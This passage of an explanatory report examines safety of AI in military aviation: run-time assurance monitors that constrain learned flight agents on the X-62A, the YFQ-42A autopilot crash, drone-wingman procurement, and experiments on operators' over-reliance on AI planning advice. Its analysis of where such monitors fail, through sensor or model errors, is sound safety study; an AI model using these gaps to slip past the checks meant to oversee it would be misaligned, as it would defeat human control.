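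Human reaction time also limits what supervision can do. In the same remarks about AI winning, Kendall said, "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose." He thought people could still supervise the AI but would lose if they tried to intervene, because even the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act. Two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour get about 160 metres nearer in three-tenths of a second. A safety pilot can catch problems that nobody thought to set a limit for, but an imminent collision needs an automatic response.

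### How run-time assurance works

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) treats the X-62A's trips as a form of run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) sets out the general theory. The theory begins with a safety limit that engineers can write as a function h(x) of the aircraft's state x, which includes its position and speed. The aircraft is within the limit as long as h(x) is zero or more.

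Checking only whether the limit holds now is not enough. In one of their examples, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is going to. The monitor therefore uses a smaller group of states, the safe set S. It contains the states from which a trusted backup controller can keep h(x) at zero or above from then on. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, which in simplified notation is

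u = u_learned if x_next is in S

u = u_backup otherwise

Here u is the command that reaches the aircraft, and x_next is the state the monitor predicts if it lets the learned controller's command through.

The aircraft starts in S. At each step, either the learned command keeps it in S, or the monitor uses the backup, which can keep it in S by definition. The aircraft therefore never leaves S, whatever the learned controller commands. This proof does not depend on how the controller works, so engineers can replace the controller without redoing it. If they relied instead on counting failure-free trials, they would have to restart the count after every retraining.

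Suppose that two aircraft are flying straight at each other, closing at 200 metres per second, and must stay at least 150 metres apart. Suppose also that the system's delay and the evasive manoeuvre together take 1.8 seconds, and that the aircraft keep closing at full speed until the manoeuvre is complete. The backup must take over when the distance is

150 + 200 × 1.8 = 510 m.

When the aircraft are 600 metres apart, the learned controller can keep flying. At 300 metres they would still be outside the 150-metre limit, but they would break it three-quarters of a second later, too soon for the backup to prevent it. A person who needed another 0.3 seconds to react would have to start at 570 metres. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, even the automatic switch to the backup would have to happen at about 1,100 metres.

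The X-62A's trips confine experiments to a smaller range of flight than an F-16 can handle, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. This buffer is cruder than calculating a safe set for each manoeuvre, but it has a long service record.

Switching is not the only option. Some monitors modify a command just enough to keep it safe, which is less disruptive than taking over completely. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on the X-62A in September 2024. It sends the aircraft a mixture of two commands:

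u = (1 − λ) × u_pilot + λ × u_backup, where λ = e^(−β·max(0, h))

In this version h measures the distance to the edge of the safe set, and the positive number β sets how gradually the monitor intervenes. λ is close to zero far from the edge, where the pilot has nearly full control, and rises to 1 at the edge, where the backup flies the aircraft. In these tests the backup made a level 180-degree turn.

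A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the monitor passed all 14 test points. The measured g-force still exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft takes a moment to respond to a command. This was the first flight of such a method on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. However, 14 successes rule out only a failure rate above about 19%, and the test used a human pilot rather than a learned agent. The closest published equivalent with a neural network, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), used a simulated X-62A.

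### When the data are wrong, or the hazard has no boundary

The proof is about a mathematical model of the aircraft. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn that its guarantees no longer hold if the real aircraft departs significantly from the model, and the same is true if the sensors are wrong. Small errors can use up much of the margin in the example above:

| What happens in the example | True distance at the switch | Closest approach |
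|---|---|---|
| Everything is as assumed | 510 m | 150 m |
| The sensor overstates the distance by 60 m | 450 m | 90 m |
| The delay and manoeuvre take 2.2 s instead of 1.8 s | 510 m | 70 m |
| The aircraft close at 250 m/s but the sensor reads 200 m/s | 510 m | 60 m |

Engineers can allow for known errors by switching earlier, at the cost of interrupting more manoeuvres that would have been safe.

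A monitor cannot detect mistaken identity from the numbers in the table, because they would be the same whether the approaching aircraft was an airliner or an enemy fighter. It can use geometry to stop an agent from firing outside an agreed zone or when a friendly aircraft is in the line of fire, but it needs another source to identify which aircraft are friendly. Patriot's computer could not have identified the descending object as a Tornado from its distance, speed and height, because the aircraft matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

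Air defence also often lacks a safe fallback action. A fighter can nearly always turn away or climb, but for an air-defence battery neither firing nor holding fire is always safe. Run-time assurance is therefore much more convincing as a way to keep a learned pilot from flying into things than as a way to protect other people from a learned system that chooses targets.

### How researchers measured pilots' trust

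ACE also studied whether pilots would trust an agent to dogfight while they managed the wider battle. That role is more realistic than the safety pilots' role, because a combat pilot who must constantly watch the agent gains little from it.

Researchers looked for signs of trust during flights because questionnaires alone would not show how pilots behave. Javorsek's slides describe giving the pilot a mission commander's task during a semi-automated dogfight and tracking where the pilot looks. Test pilots made many such flights in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses. According to a presentation to NDIA, a defence-industry association, the measures included heart rate, eye movements, attention to other tasks and whether the pilot took over.

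These signs can be ambiguous, because a pilot who rarely looks at the agent may trust it or may be overloaded. Judging whether trust is calibrated also requires a measure of the agent's reliability. The presentation proposed a third-party assessment based on the agent's earlier performance in similar situations. It also cited a 2006 study in which people calibrated their trust better when they saw the system's changing confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that the first phase of the research, led by the software company SoarTech, measured and modelled pilots' trust. The next step was to compare that trust with the agent's capabilities.

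In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (January 2026), Smith and Schnell tested an aid that helps pilots divide their attention. Pilots did combat tasks during real manoeuvres while the researchers simulated an agent's control of the aircraft. With the aid, pilots performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The better performance is encouraging, but more trust is good only if pilots had trusted the agents too little before. Testing that would require agents that sometimes fail, to see whether pilots notice.

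Test pilots may also be poor stand-ins for the people who will eventually do this job. They know an experimental system may fail, and they look for failures. A squadron pilot who has flown a hundred uneventful missions with an agent has less reason to check it, which is the pattern Bainbridge described in control rooms.

### From simulated targets to live sensors

The flights continued after the first dogfights. In May 2024, Kendall rode in the X-62A while an agent chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, 2024). In December 2025, the Air Force announced an upgrade that would give the aircraft a radar and other sensors so that agents could face more complex situations (The Aviationist, *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing*, 2025).

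In April 2026, an agent flying the X-62A carried out 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet trainer over eight flights, using live data from an infrared pod under the aircraft to find its target, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). Earlier tests had relied more on simulated target information, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). Using live sensor data narrows one of the gaps between the tests and combat, but the T-38 was still a cooperative target. If the monitor has to depend on the same sensor, its data also becomes harder to get right, because infrared sensors measure direction well but, unlike radar, do not measure distance directly.

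A second set of tests that month put another company's agent on the aircraft and tried stricter safety rules for keeping it within user-set limits. Kohler describes the tests in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* but does not report how often the rules were triggered.

ACE's successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is moving to ordinary F-16s. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, using a kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several agents at once in combat beyond visual range, and eventually to let human pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how trustworthy such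 agents would be in war.

DARPA's announcement describes the pilot's switch but no equivalent of the X-62A's 200 monitored limits. Before agents fly close to other aircraft, a safety authority should find out what would stop them if the pilot was slow to act. Uncrewed wingmen will have no pilot aboard to take over when a safety trip disconnects the agent, so the backup system will have to fly the aircraft safely until someone on the ground takes control or it lands.

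## Collaborative Combat Aircraft: taking risk in testing to reduce it in service

The first uncrewed wingmen are already on order. The US Air Force calls them Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). They are jets without a cockpit that will fly alongside crewed fighters, carry missiles and take direction from a fighter pilot. General Atomics, which makes the Predator and Reaper drones, builds one design, the YFQ-42A. Anduril, a defence company founded in 2017, builds the other, the YFQ-44A. (The Y marks a prototype, and the production versions are the FQ-42 and FQ-44.)

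Both prototypes first flew in the second half of 2025. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed. The colonel in charge of the programme said the response to the crash supported his approach of taking risks in testing to avoid them in operations. That reasoning is sound for some kinds of fault but much weaker for others.

### What the pilot commands

Each aircraft has two layers of software, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains. Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, handles the basics of flying. Mission autonomy, sometimes called the "AI pilot", turns a person's basic directions into specific manoeuvres and passes them to the flight autonomy. A fighter pilot therefore directs a CCA without steering it, perhaps by designating a target and leaving the software to work out how to fly the attack.

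The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft. It owns the technical rules for connecting the two, so that any approved mission software should run on either design. In February 2026 a YFQ-44A switched between Shield AI's and Anduril's mission software during a single flight, according to Forecast International's *AI Pilots, Names, Missiles, and Engines*. Shield AI also supplied one of the learned agents that flew the X-62A. But the Air Force's contract announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, does not state how much of the new software is learned.

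This separation helps safety because engineers can replace the mission software without touching the software that keeps the aircraft in the air. But it also multiplies the combinations to test. Two aircraft and six approved software suppliers make 12 pairings, and every update to either layer creates another configuration.

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an air-to-air missile at a simulated target. In its summary of the test, the U.S. Air Force stressed "the retention of human oversight for weapon release". "Oversight" could mean that a person must authorise each shot, as in one of Patriot's two modes, or only that a person can stop a shot, as in the other.

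### The crash of 6 April 2026

The YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off near an airport owned by General Atomics in the California desert. The aircraft was destroyed, but nobody was hurt. The Air Force stopped flying the type for just over six weeks while it and the company reviewed the accident. The review found that the autopilot had caused the crash by miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). Engineers changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the changes, and flights resumed in May.

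In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), David Alexander, president of the General Atomics division that builds the aircraft, says the company's standard autopilot has flown nearly 700,000 sorties, but on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new one that could make a fighter's sharp turns without overstressing the aircraft. The new autopilot had made only about 43 flights by the time of the interview.

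The new autopilot uses a technique called inversion, which works backwards from the desired motion, through a mathematical model of the aircraft, to the control movements that will produce it. Errors in the model therefore cause errors in the control movements. If the software assumes an aircraft is 10% lighter than it is, then in level flight it will command only 90% of the lift the aircraft needs, and the aircraft will accelerate downwards at a tenth of g. Without a correction, it will sink about 12 metres in five seconds and 49 metres in ten, which matters a great deal just after take-off.

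A working autopilot would normally sense the sinking and add lift. An error in the centre of gravity can be harder to recover from because it changes how strongly the nose responds to each control movement, which may make the autopilot's correction too weak or too strong. General Atomics did not say in its statement how large the YFQ-42A's error was, what caused it or why ground testing had missed it.

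The autopilot is separate from the mission software that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace were developing for the programme. The published cause of the crash did not involve a learned tactical agent, so the crash is not evidence for or against letting learned software choose an aircraft's tactics.

A learned agent could choose every manoeuvre correctly and still lose the aircraft if the supposedly simpler software beneath it is wrong. On the X-62A, the software that confined the learned agents dated from the late 1990s, and a safety pilot backed it up. On the YFQ-42A, a new autopilot has to enforce the aircraft's limits, whatever the mission software commands. Even 43 flights without a failure would have shown only that the autopilot's failure rate was below about 7% per flight, with 95% confidence.

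### When a crash in testing prevents one in service

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk" (Breaking Defense, *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*). Any new aircraft has faults that somebody will eventually find. If testers find them early, the programme loses a prototype and some time. If a squadron finds them in war, it may lose the mission and crewed aircraft relying on the drone. It therefore makes sense to fly early and accept some crashes.

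"Validates" is too strong a word for a single accident. Flight testing did expose the fault, but more ground testing of the autopilot might have exposed it without destroying an aircraft. Helfrich also said that the team had "pushed the envelope", but an error in weight and balance soon after take-off does not sound like a problem found at the edge of the aircraft's performance. When announcing the return to flight, neither he nor General Atomics said what the accident flight was supposed to test.

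The argument also depends on how often a fault appears. The table uses the first section's formula for failure-free runs to compare three invented faults. The last column assumes that 500 aircraft each fly 20 times a year and that nobody fixes the fault.

| Flights on which the fault destroys the aircraft | Chance that 43 test flights reveal it | Chance that 1,000 test flights reveal it | Aircraft lost per year in service |
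|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 58% | Almost 100% | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 63% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 10% | 1 |

Early flying is a good way to find common faults. The YFQ-42A's fault was probably one of these, because it appeared within a few dozen flights. Rare faults take many more flights to find, however willing the programme is to lose aircraft. Some faults would never appear in these tests, because they occur only when an enemy jams radios or sends decoys.

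The programme's tests have also been safer so far because nobody was aboard or underneath the aircraft, but that protection is already weakening. Crewed fighters began flying beside both types in the summer of 2026, and an autopilot fault during close formation could kill a pilot. In December four of the drones flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida. Trevithick and Altman, in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (2026), thought it certain that crewed aircraft had escorted them. Before each such step, the Air Force should reassess whether a crash could kill someone.

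Having a second design also helped the Air Force keep learning, because airmen continued to fly the YFQ-44A while the YFQ-42A was grounded. That probably made it easier to keep the YFQ-42A on the ground until the review was finished. But a second design protects only against faults that the two do not share. The Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier of mission software by summer 2027. If most aircraft of both types then run the same software, one fault in it could ground them all.

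Finally, people who find a fault have to share what they learned. General Atomics corrected the autopilot error. Finding out why its checks missed that error could help it remove others, and Anduril could benefit from the answer too. The public statements about the return to flight describe the software fix but no change to how either company tests.

### A faster schedule and a larger fleet

Alexander told Trimble, "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick." On 16 June 2026, the Air Force announced contracts to finish developing both aircraft and produce them. This was 26 days after General Atomics announced the YFQ-42A's return to flight. The Air Force had awarded the contracts four months ahead of schedule, while the whole Pentagon was under pressure to field new technology faster.

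The planned fleet has also grown. In June the Air Force expected to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In September Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, said at least 500 would be in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). The Air Force has asked for $996.5 million to start buying them in 2027. It once expected each aircraft to cost about $30 million, roughly a third of the price of an F-35, and officials say actual costs are lower.

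Schedule pressure can undermine Helfrich's argument because two different policies both look like accepting test risk. One is to fly a prototype sooner, knowing that it may crash, so that faults are found earlier. The other is to do fewer tests before the aircraft enters service, which leaves squadrons to find the faults. A programme with a fixed delivery date can shift from the first policy to the second whenever a crash or a software problem uses up time set aside for testing.

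Before the YFQ-44A's first flight, Anduril said that flying the aircraft semi-autonomously from the start would let it "leapfrog" parts of testing (Losey, 2025, *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*). Skipping those steps may be sensible if they concern remote piloting that nobody will use in service, but not if they would have revealed how the aircraft behaves when the autonomy fails.

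Starting production early makes faults found late more expensive to fix. Engineers can copy a software correction to every aircraft fairly cheaply once they have tested it, but if they find a structural fault after 150 deliveries, they have to repair all 150 aircraft.

The mission software also has a tight timetable. Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing through two six-month phases, and the Air Force chose them partly for their ability to meet an "aggressive schedule". But the Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs, which gives operators more influence than they had over the McCain's touchscreens. How far this improves safety depends on whether they are asked to judge the ways the software fails as well as its performance in combat.

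### Writing the procedures while the aircraft is still changing

The Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, is responsible for working out how squadrons will use the aircraft. The unit gives operators the kind of early role that Hawley recommended for air defence.

In April 2026 its airmen flew several YFQ-44A sorties from Edwards Air Force Base without relying on engineers or test pilots to operate the drone. They used the sorties to refine procedures for deploying and maintaining the aircraft at bases that an enemy might attack. These airmen represent a future squadron better than the X-62A's test pilots did, although people who volunteer for an experimental unit may be more skilled and enthusiastic than average.

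During Valiant Shield, a large exercise in the Pacific, the unit also worked with Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a drone first developed for Australia. *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* (D'Urso, 2026) describes a flight with a crewed F-15EX and a trial of an improvised site for rearming and refuelling aircraft.

In early October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A drone in flight for the first time. The pilot gave the drone "high-level tactical directives", and its software then carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). On earlier flights with crewed fighters, the fighter pilots had not controlled the drones. An F-22 pilot had already directed an older General Atomics drone, the MQ-20, in 2025, so the October flight mainly showed that an F-22 pilot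 can also direct a drone the Air Force is buying.

A month later, drones running Shield AI's software flew in formation with each other and practised air combat beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The four aircraft that crossed the country in December were on their way to Emerald Flag, which will be the programme's first exercise with a large mixed force. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, expects the CCAs to play a small part. He wants to learn whether the radio and the button for designating a target work, and how pilots come to trust the aircraft.

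Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary who rode in the X-62A, has also said that simulations and exercises will be the key to trust (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). But an exercise in which everything works will raise pilots' trust whether or not the aircraft is reliable. To calibrate that trust, the unit should run some sorties, at first in simulators, in which a drone misunderstands an order or reports the wrong target, and record how long pilots take to notice.

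### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, tells his team that "speed kills, wear a seatbelt". On 1 December 2026, he warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the sensors and aircraft are connected. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that he wants the interface to make a complex battle simple enough for largely intuitive decisions.

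Helfrich is more optimistic. He said that pilots new to the aircraft wanted every piece of information and control over every detail, but asked to see less as they became more comfortable (Seck (2026), in *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*). They may have learned which information they did not need, but they may also have stopped checking a system that had not yet failed, as Bainbridge would have predicted. The anecdote fits both explanations, and only a test in which the hidden information sometimes mattered could distinguish them.

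The Air Force has not made clear how many drones it expects one person to manage. Trevithick cites past proposals that range from three to eight per crewed fighter. If a pilot could spare 30 seconds of every minute from flying and fighting, three drones would get ten seconds each per minute, and eight would get less than four. These are averages, and demand would peak when an enemy appears, because several drones are likely to need a decision at once. In the October flight one pilot directed one drone, so it provides little evidence of how many a pilot can manage.

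Software can reduce the pilot's workload by requiring fewer decisions, but each decision then covers more. A pilot who approves one attack by eight aircraft has less to do than one who approves eight separate attacks, but is also less likely to notice that one of the eight targets is wrong.

The interface and the transfer of control pose more familiar problems. Designers have so far concentrated on touchscreen tablets in the cockpit. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want to pass control of drones to one another during operations. The McCain's crew lost track of who was steering even though every station was on the same ship. Pilots in different aircraft and services will need an unmistakable sign of who is directing each drone and a way to refuse an unexpected transfer.

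They will also need to know what a drone does when it loses contact with all of them. If it flies home, an enemy can remove it from the fight by jamming its radio. If it carries on with its last order, it may attack after the situation has changed, with nobody able to call it back. The Air Force did not say in its June contract announcement which it has chosen. Whether the drone could still fire its weapons depends on what "human oversight" means, since a drone that needs a person's approval for each shot would have to hold its fire once the link was gone.

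## Experiments with AI advice: when operators decide better and when they follow errors

A fighter pilot who approves an attack by eight drones is judging a plan that software wrote. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft from ground stations and radar planes, may soon judge such plans for much larger operations. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to see how AI could help these managers. Companies and military programmers wrote planning tools, and the Air Force compared the results with what people produced without them.

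The tools were far faster than people, and in the third experiment the best tool was also more accurate. The official accounts don't report how often operators accepted a bad plan, which is the most important figure for safety. Laboratory studies measure this, but mostly with civilians doing much simpler tasks.

### Three planning experiments

The first experiment, in April 2025, dealt with an early step in battle management: working out which actions, such as an attack, a rescue or a resupply flight, are possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the map. Four companies and an Air Force coding team wrote the tools, and American and Canadian battle managers tried them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how the battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual equipment and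 then a similar one with the new tools. With the tools, they made decisions in a seventh of the time on average. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and found three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

All participants worked unaided first, so practice may account for part of the sevenfold gain, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. The decision time is a useful result because it measures people and software working together.

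The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes a July experiment in which six companies and a military team built tools to choose the best available weapon for a target. The developers watched crews do the job by hand, and the final demonstrations compared crews using the tools with unaided crews. The main results mostly concern the software, which made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with about the same accuracy. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

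Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the experiments, gave a smaller ratio in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. The ratios may differ because his covers one problem and the official figure covers the whole session.

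The third experiment, in September, was the most demanding. British operators joined the Americans and Canadians, and the task was to write courses of action for problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The best tool took less than a minute, and 97% of its plans met both criteria.

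### What 97% against 48% compares

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team behind the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved other kinds of forces. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew.

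People and software received the same roughly 20 pages of briefing documents. The people often forgot or misremembered parts of them, while the best tools retained everything. The company behind the winning tool had also adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative passages so that its software could use them.

These conditions favoured the software, but a real war would also bring unfamiliar problems and too little time. Even so, they make 48% a poor estimate of how trained staff would perform on the problems they train for. The 97% may also depend on someone tidying the data beforehand, and the one-minute figure leaves out the time that takes.

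The comparison also sets the best tool against people in general, and picking the best tool after seeing the scores exaggerates how good it is. Suppose six tools each produce valid plans 80% of the time, and judges score 30 plans from each. By luck alone, the best of the six will score about 89% on average. Such luck cannot explain a gap of 49 percentage points. But neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports the other tools' scores, which would show what a typical product can do.

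A bigger limitation is that 97% is the software's score without an operator. The Air Force intends people to make the final decisions, so it needs a score for the final plans, after an operator has accepted, changed or rejected the software's proposals. An operator could raise the score by catching errors in the other 3% or lower it by spoiling good plans.

The operator must also be able to read what the software produces. The July experiment produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or 300 per problem. In one case, only 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid. At that rate, 1,800 of the 6,000 solutions would be wrong, and checking an hour's output at ten seconds per solution would take almost 17 hours. In practice, the software would have to give the operator a shortlist, and safety would depend partly on how it selected those solutions.

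### A plan that ignored the weather

Claude told The War Zone that some of the July options were not completely viable, such as a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The site's headline calls such errors hallucinations, a word that usually refers to things a language model has made up. In this case the weapon and the target could both be real, and the plan could contain no false statements. It fails because it doesn't account for the cloud, and a busy operator would find that omission harder to notice than an invented detail. Claude said that two weeks had not been long enough to build in checks, and that a person would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future.

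Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations in September. The developers had designed their tools to reduce the risk, and the organisers monitored the output throughout. The tools also worked from a fixed briefing package prepared by people, a well-tested way to stop a language model inventing facts. Ohlund still warned that language models may misread military jargon and acronyms that were not in their training data.

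The September result is of little use for assessing the July error, because the simulation did not fully include weather. The organisers added it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the tools may never have had to work out that cloud would stop a weapon's sensor from working. Nobody saw the best tool hallucinate, but some of its plans were still not viable.

Luke Cropsey, an acquisition officer, favours giving AI narrow tasks at first. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators then still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like and can second-guess the software. But more than half of the plans people wrote in the September experiment were invalid, so their intuition about that kind of problem was not very good, which makes Cropsey's argument harder to rely on. Recognising a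 bad plan may be easier than writing a good one, but that needs testing.

### How readily people give up a right answer

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how much 9,000 adults in nine countries relied on advice. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They practised five times and then did ten timed rounds. In most of the timed rounds, an adviser recommended an answer after participants had given their own, and they could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested, and whether it was right.

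People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after its advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident.

The curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could make people rely on it more, at least until they learned its limits. But the experiment compared people who already differed, rather than teaching them about AI. Few participants were experts, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching also includes taking good advice, so it is not the same as error.

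Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured errors more directly. They asked people to imagine choosing targets for a drone. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking them as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot that had admitted it was fallible gave an opinion, which was generated at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

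When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% in the second (423 participants). In the first experiment, participants were right 72% of the time before they heard from the robot and 54% of the time after it disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%.

Changing one's mind is reasonable if the adviser is more reliable. Participants tended to give way to the robot when they were unsure. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 49 out of 100 in answers they later reversed and 66 in answers they kept. They never learned whether any answer was right, so they could not easily discover that the robot was guessing. In the second experiment, they rated it as better at the task than themselves. Their mistake was to assume an ability that nobody had demonstrated. An operator with a new planning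 tool could make the same mistake, especially if the results of a strike took days to assess.

Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures. The experiment shows how far people will defer to AI advice when they are uncertain and have no feedback, but not how often a trained analyst would defer.

### Experiments with military cadets

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the aircraft task from the nine-country survey. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 civilians from that survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%, but the trials counted include those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for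 civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

The cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how much the adviser had been tested. They switched 8.5% of the time when they read that it had been tested extensively and 4.6% when testing was still under way. The civilians' rate barely changed.

Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets took part three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. People who choose a military career may also differ from other students before training begins.

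The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials and civilians in 45%, which would be a serious case of under-trust. The figure for cadets is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which correct advice merely confirmed a cadet's first answer, and keeping a right answer is not a sign of distrust. Four of the nine possible conditions involved correct or incorrect AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each would have received such advice about 524 times. The analysis covers 516 trials, which is nearly all of them.

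Still, operators sometimes trust AI too little. The War Zone describes an earlier DARPA test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, because the pilot was convinced it was dangerous.

These experiments lasted minutes, but a military adviser might work with the same officer for months. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave 62 US military cadets an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. The cadets then faced a fictional war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to doing the reverse. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

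Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer after this advice, including 49% of those advised by a robot and 48% of those advised by a person. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead. Of the 30 who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their original answer.

The dilemma has no correct answer, so these results measure influence, not error. The groups were also small, so the true difference between robot and human advice could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. But after three months of working with an adviser, the cadets could clearly still be swayed by its suggestions, and many followed whichever recommendation came last. Tossell and colleagues recommend that such systems present competing values together.

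None of these experiments measured how often serving officers follow a language model's mistakes. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gives two reasons they might do so often. Language models give fluent explanations that make their advice seem more credible, and people are especially likely to skip checking when they have a lot to think about. The September battle managers were in that position, with an hour to solve unfamiliar problems.

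### Why adding a person can lower the score

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

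| Comparison | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone beats the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beats the person | −0.54 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of choices | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that create something, such as text | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

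AI helped people in 85% of the studies, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. But where the AI alone did better than people alone, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When the same researchers used pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

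Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the software, while less skilled people overrule it in the wrong cases. The September experiment resembles the hotel reviews. Suppose the best tool produces 100 plans, 97 of them valid, and an operator rejects two of the three bad plans but also five good ones. If the operator replaces all seven with their own plans, about half of which are valid, the total falls from 97 valid plans to about 95.

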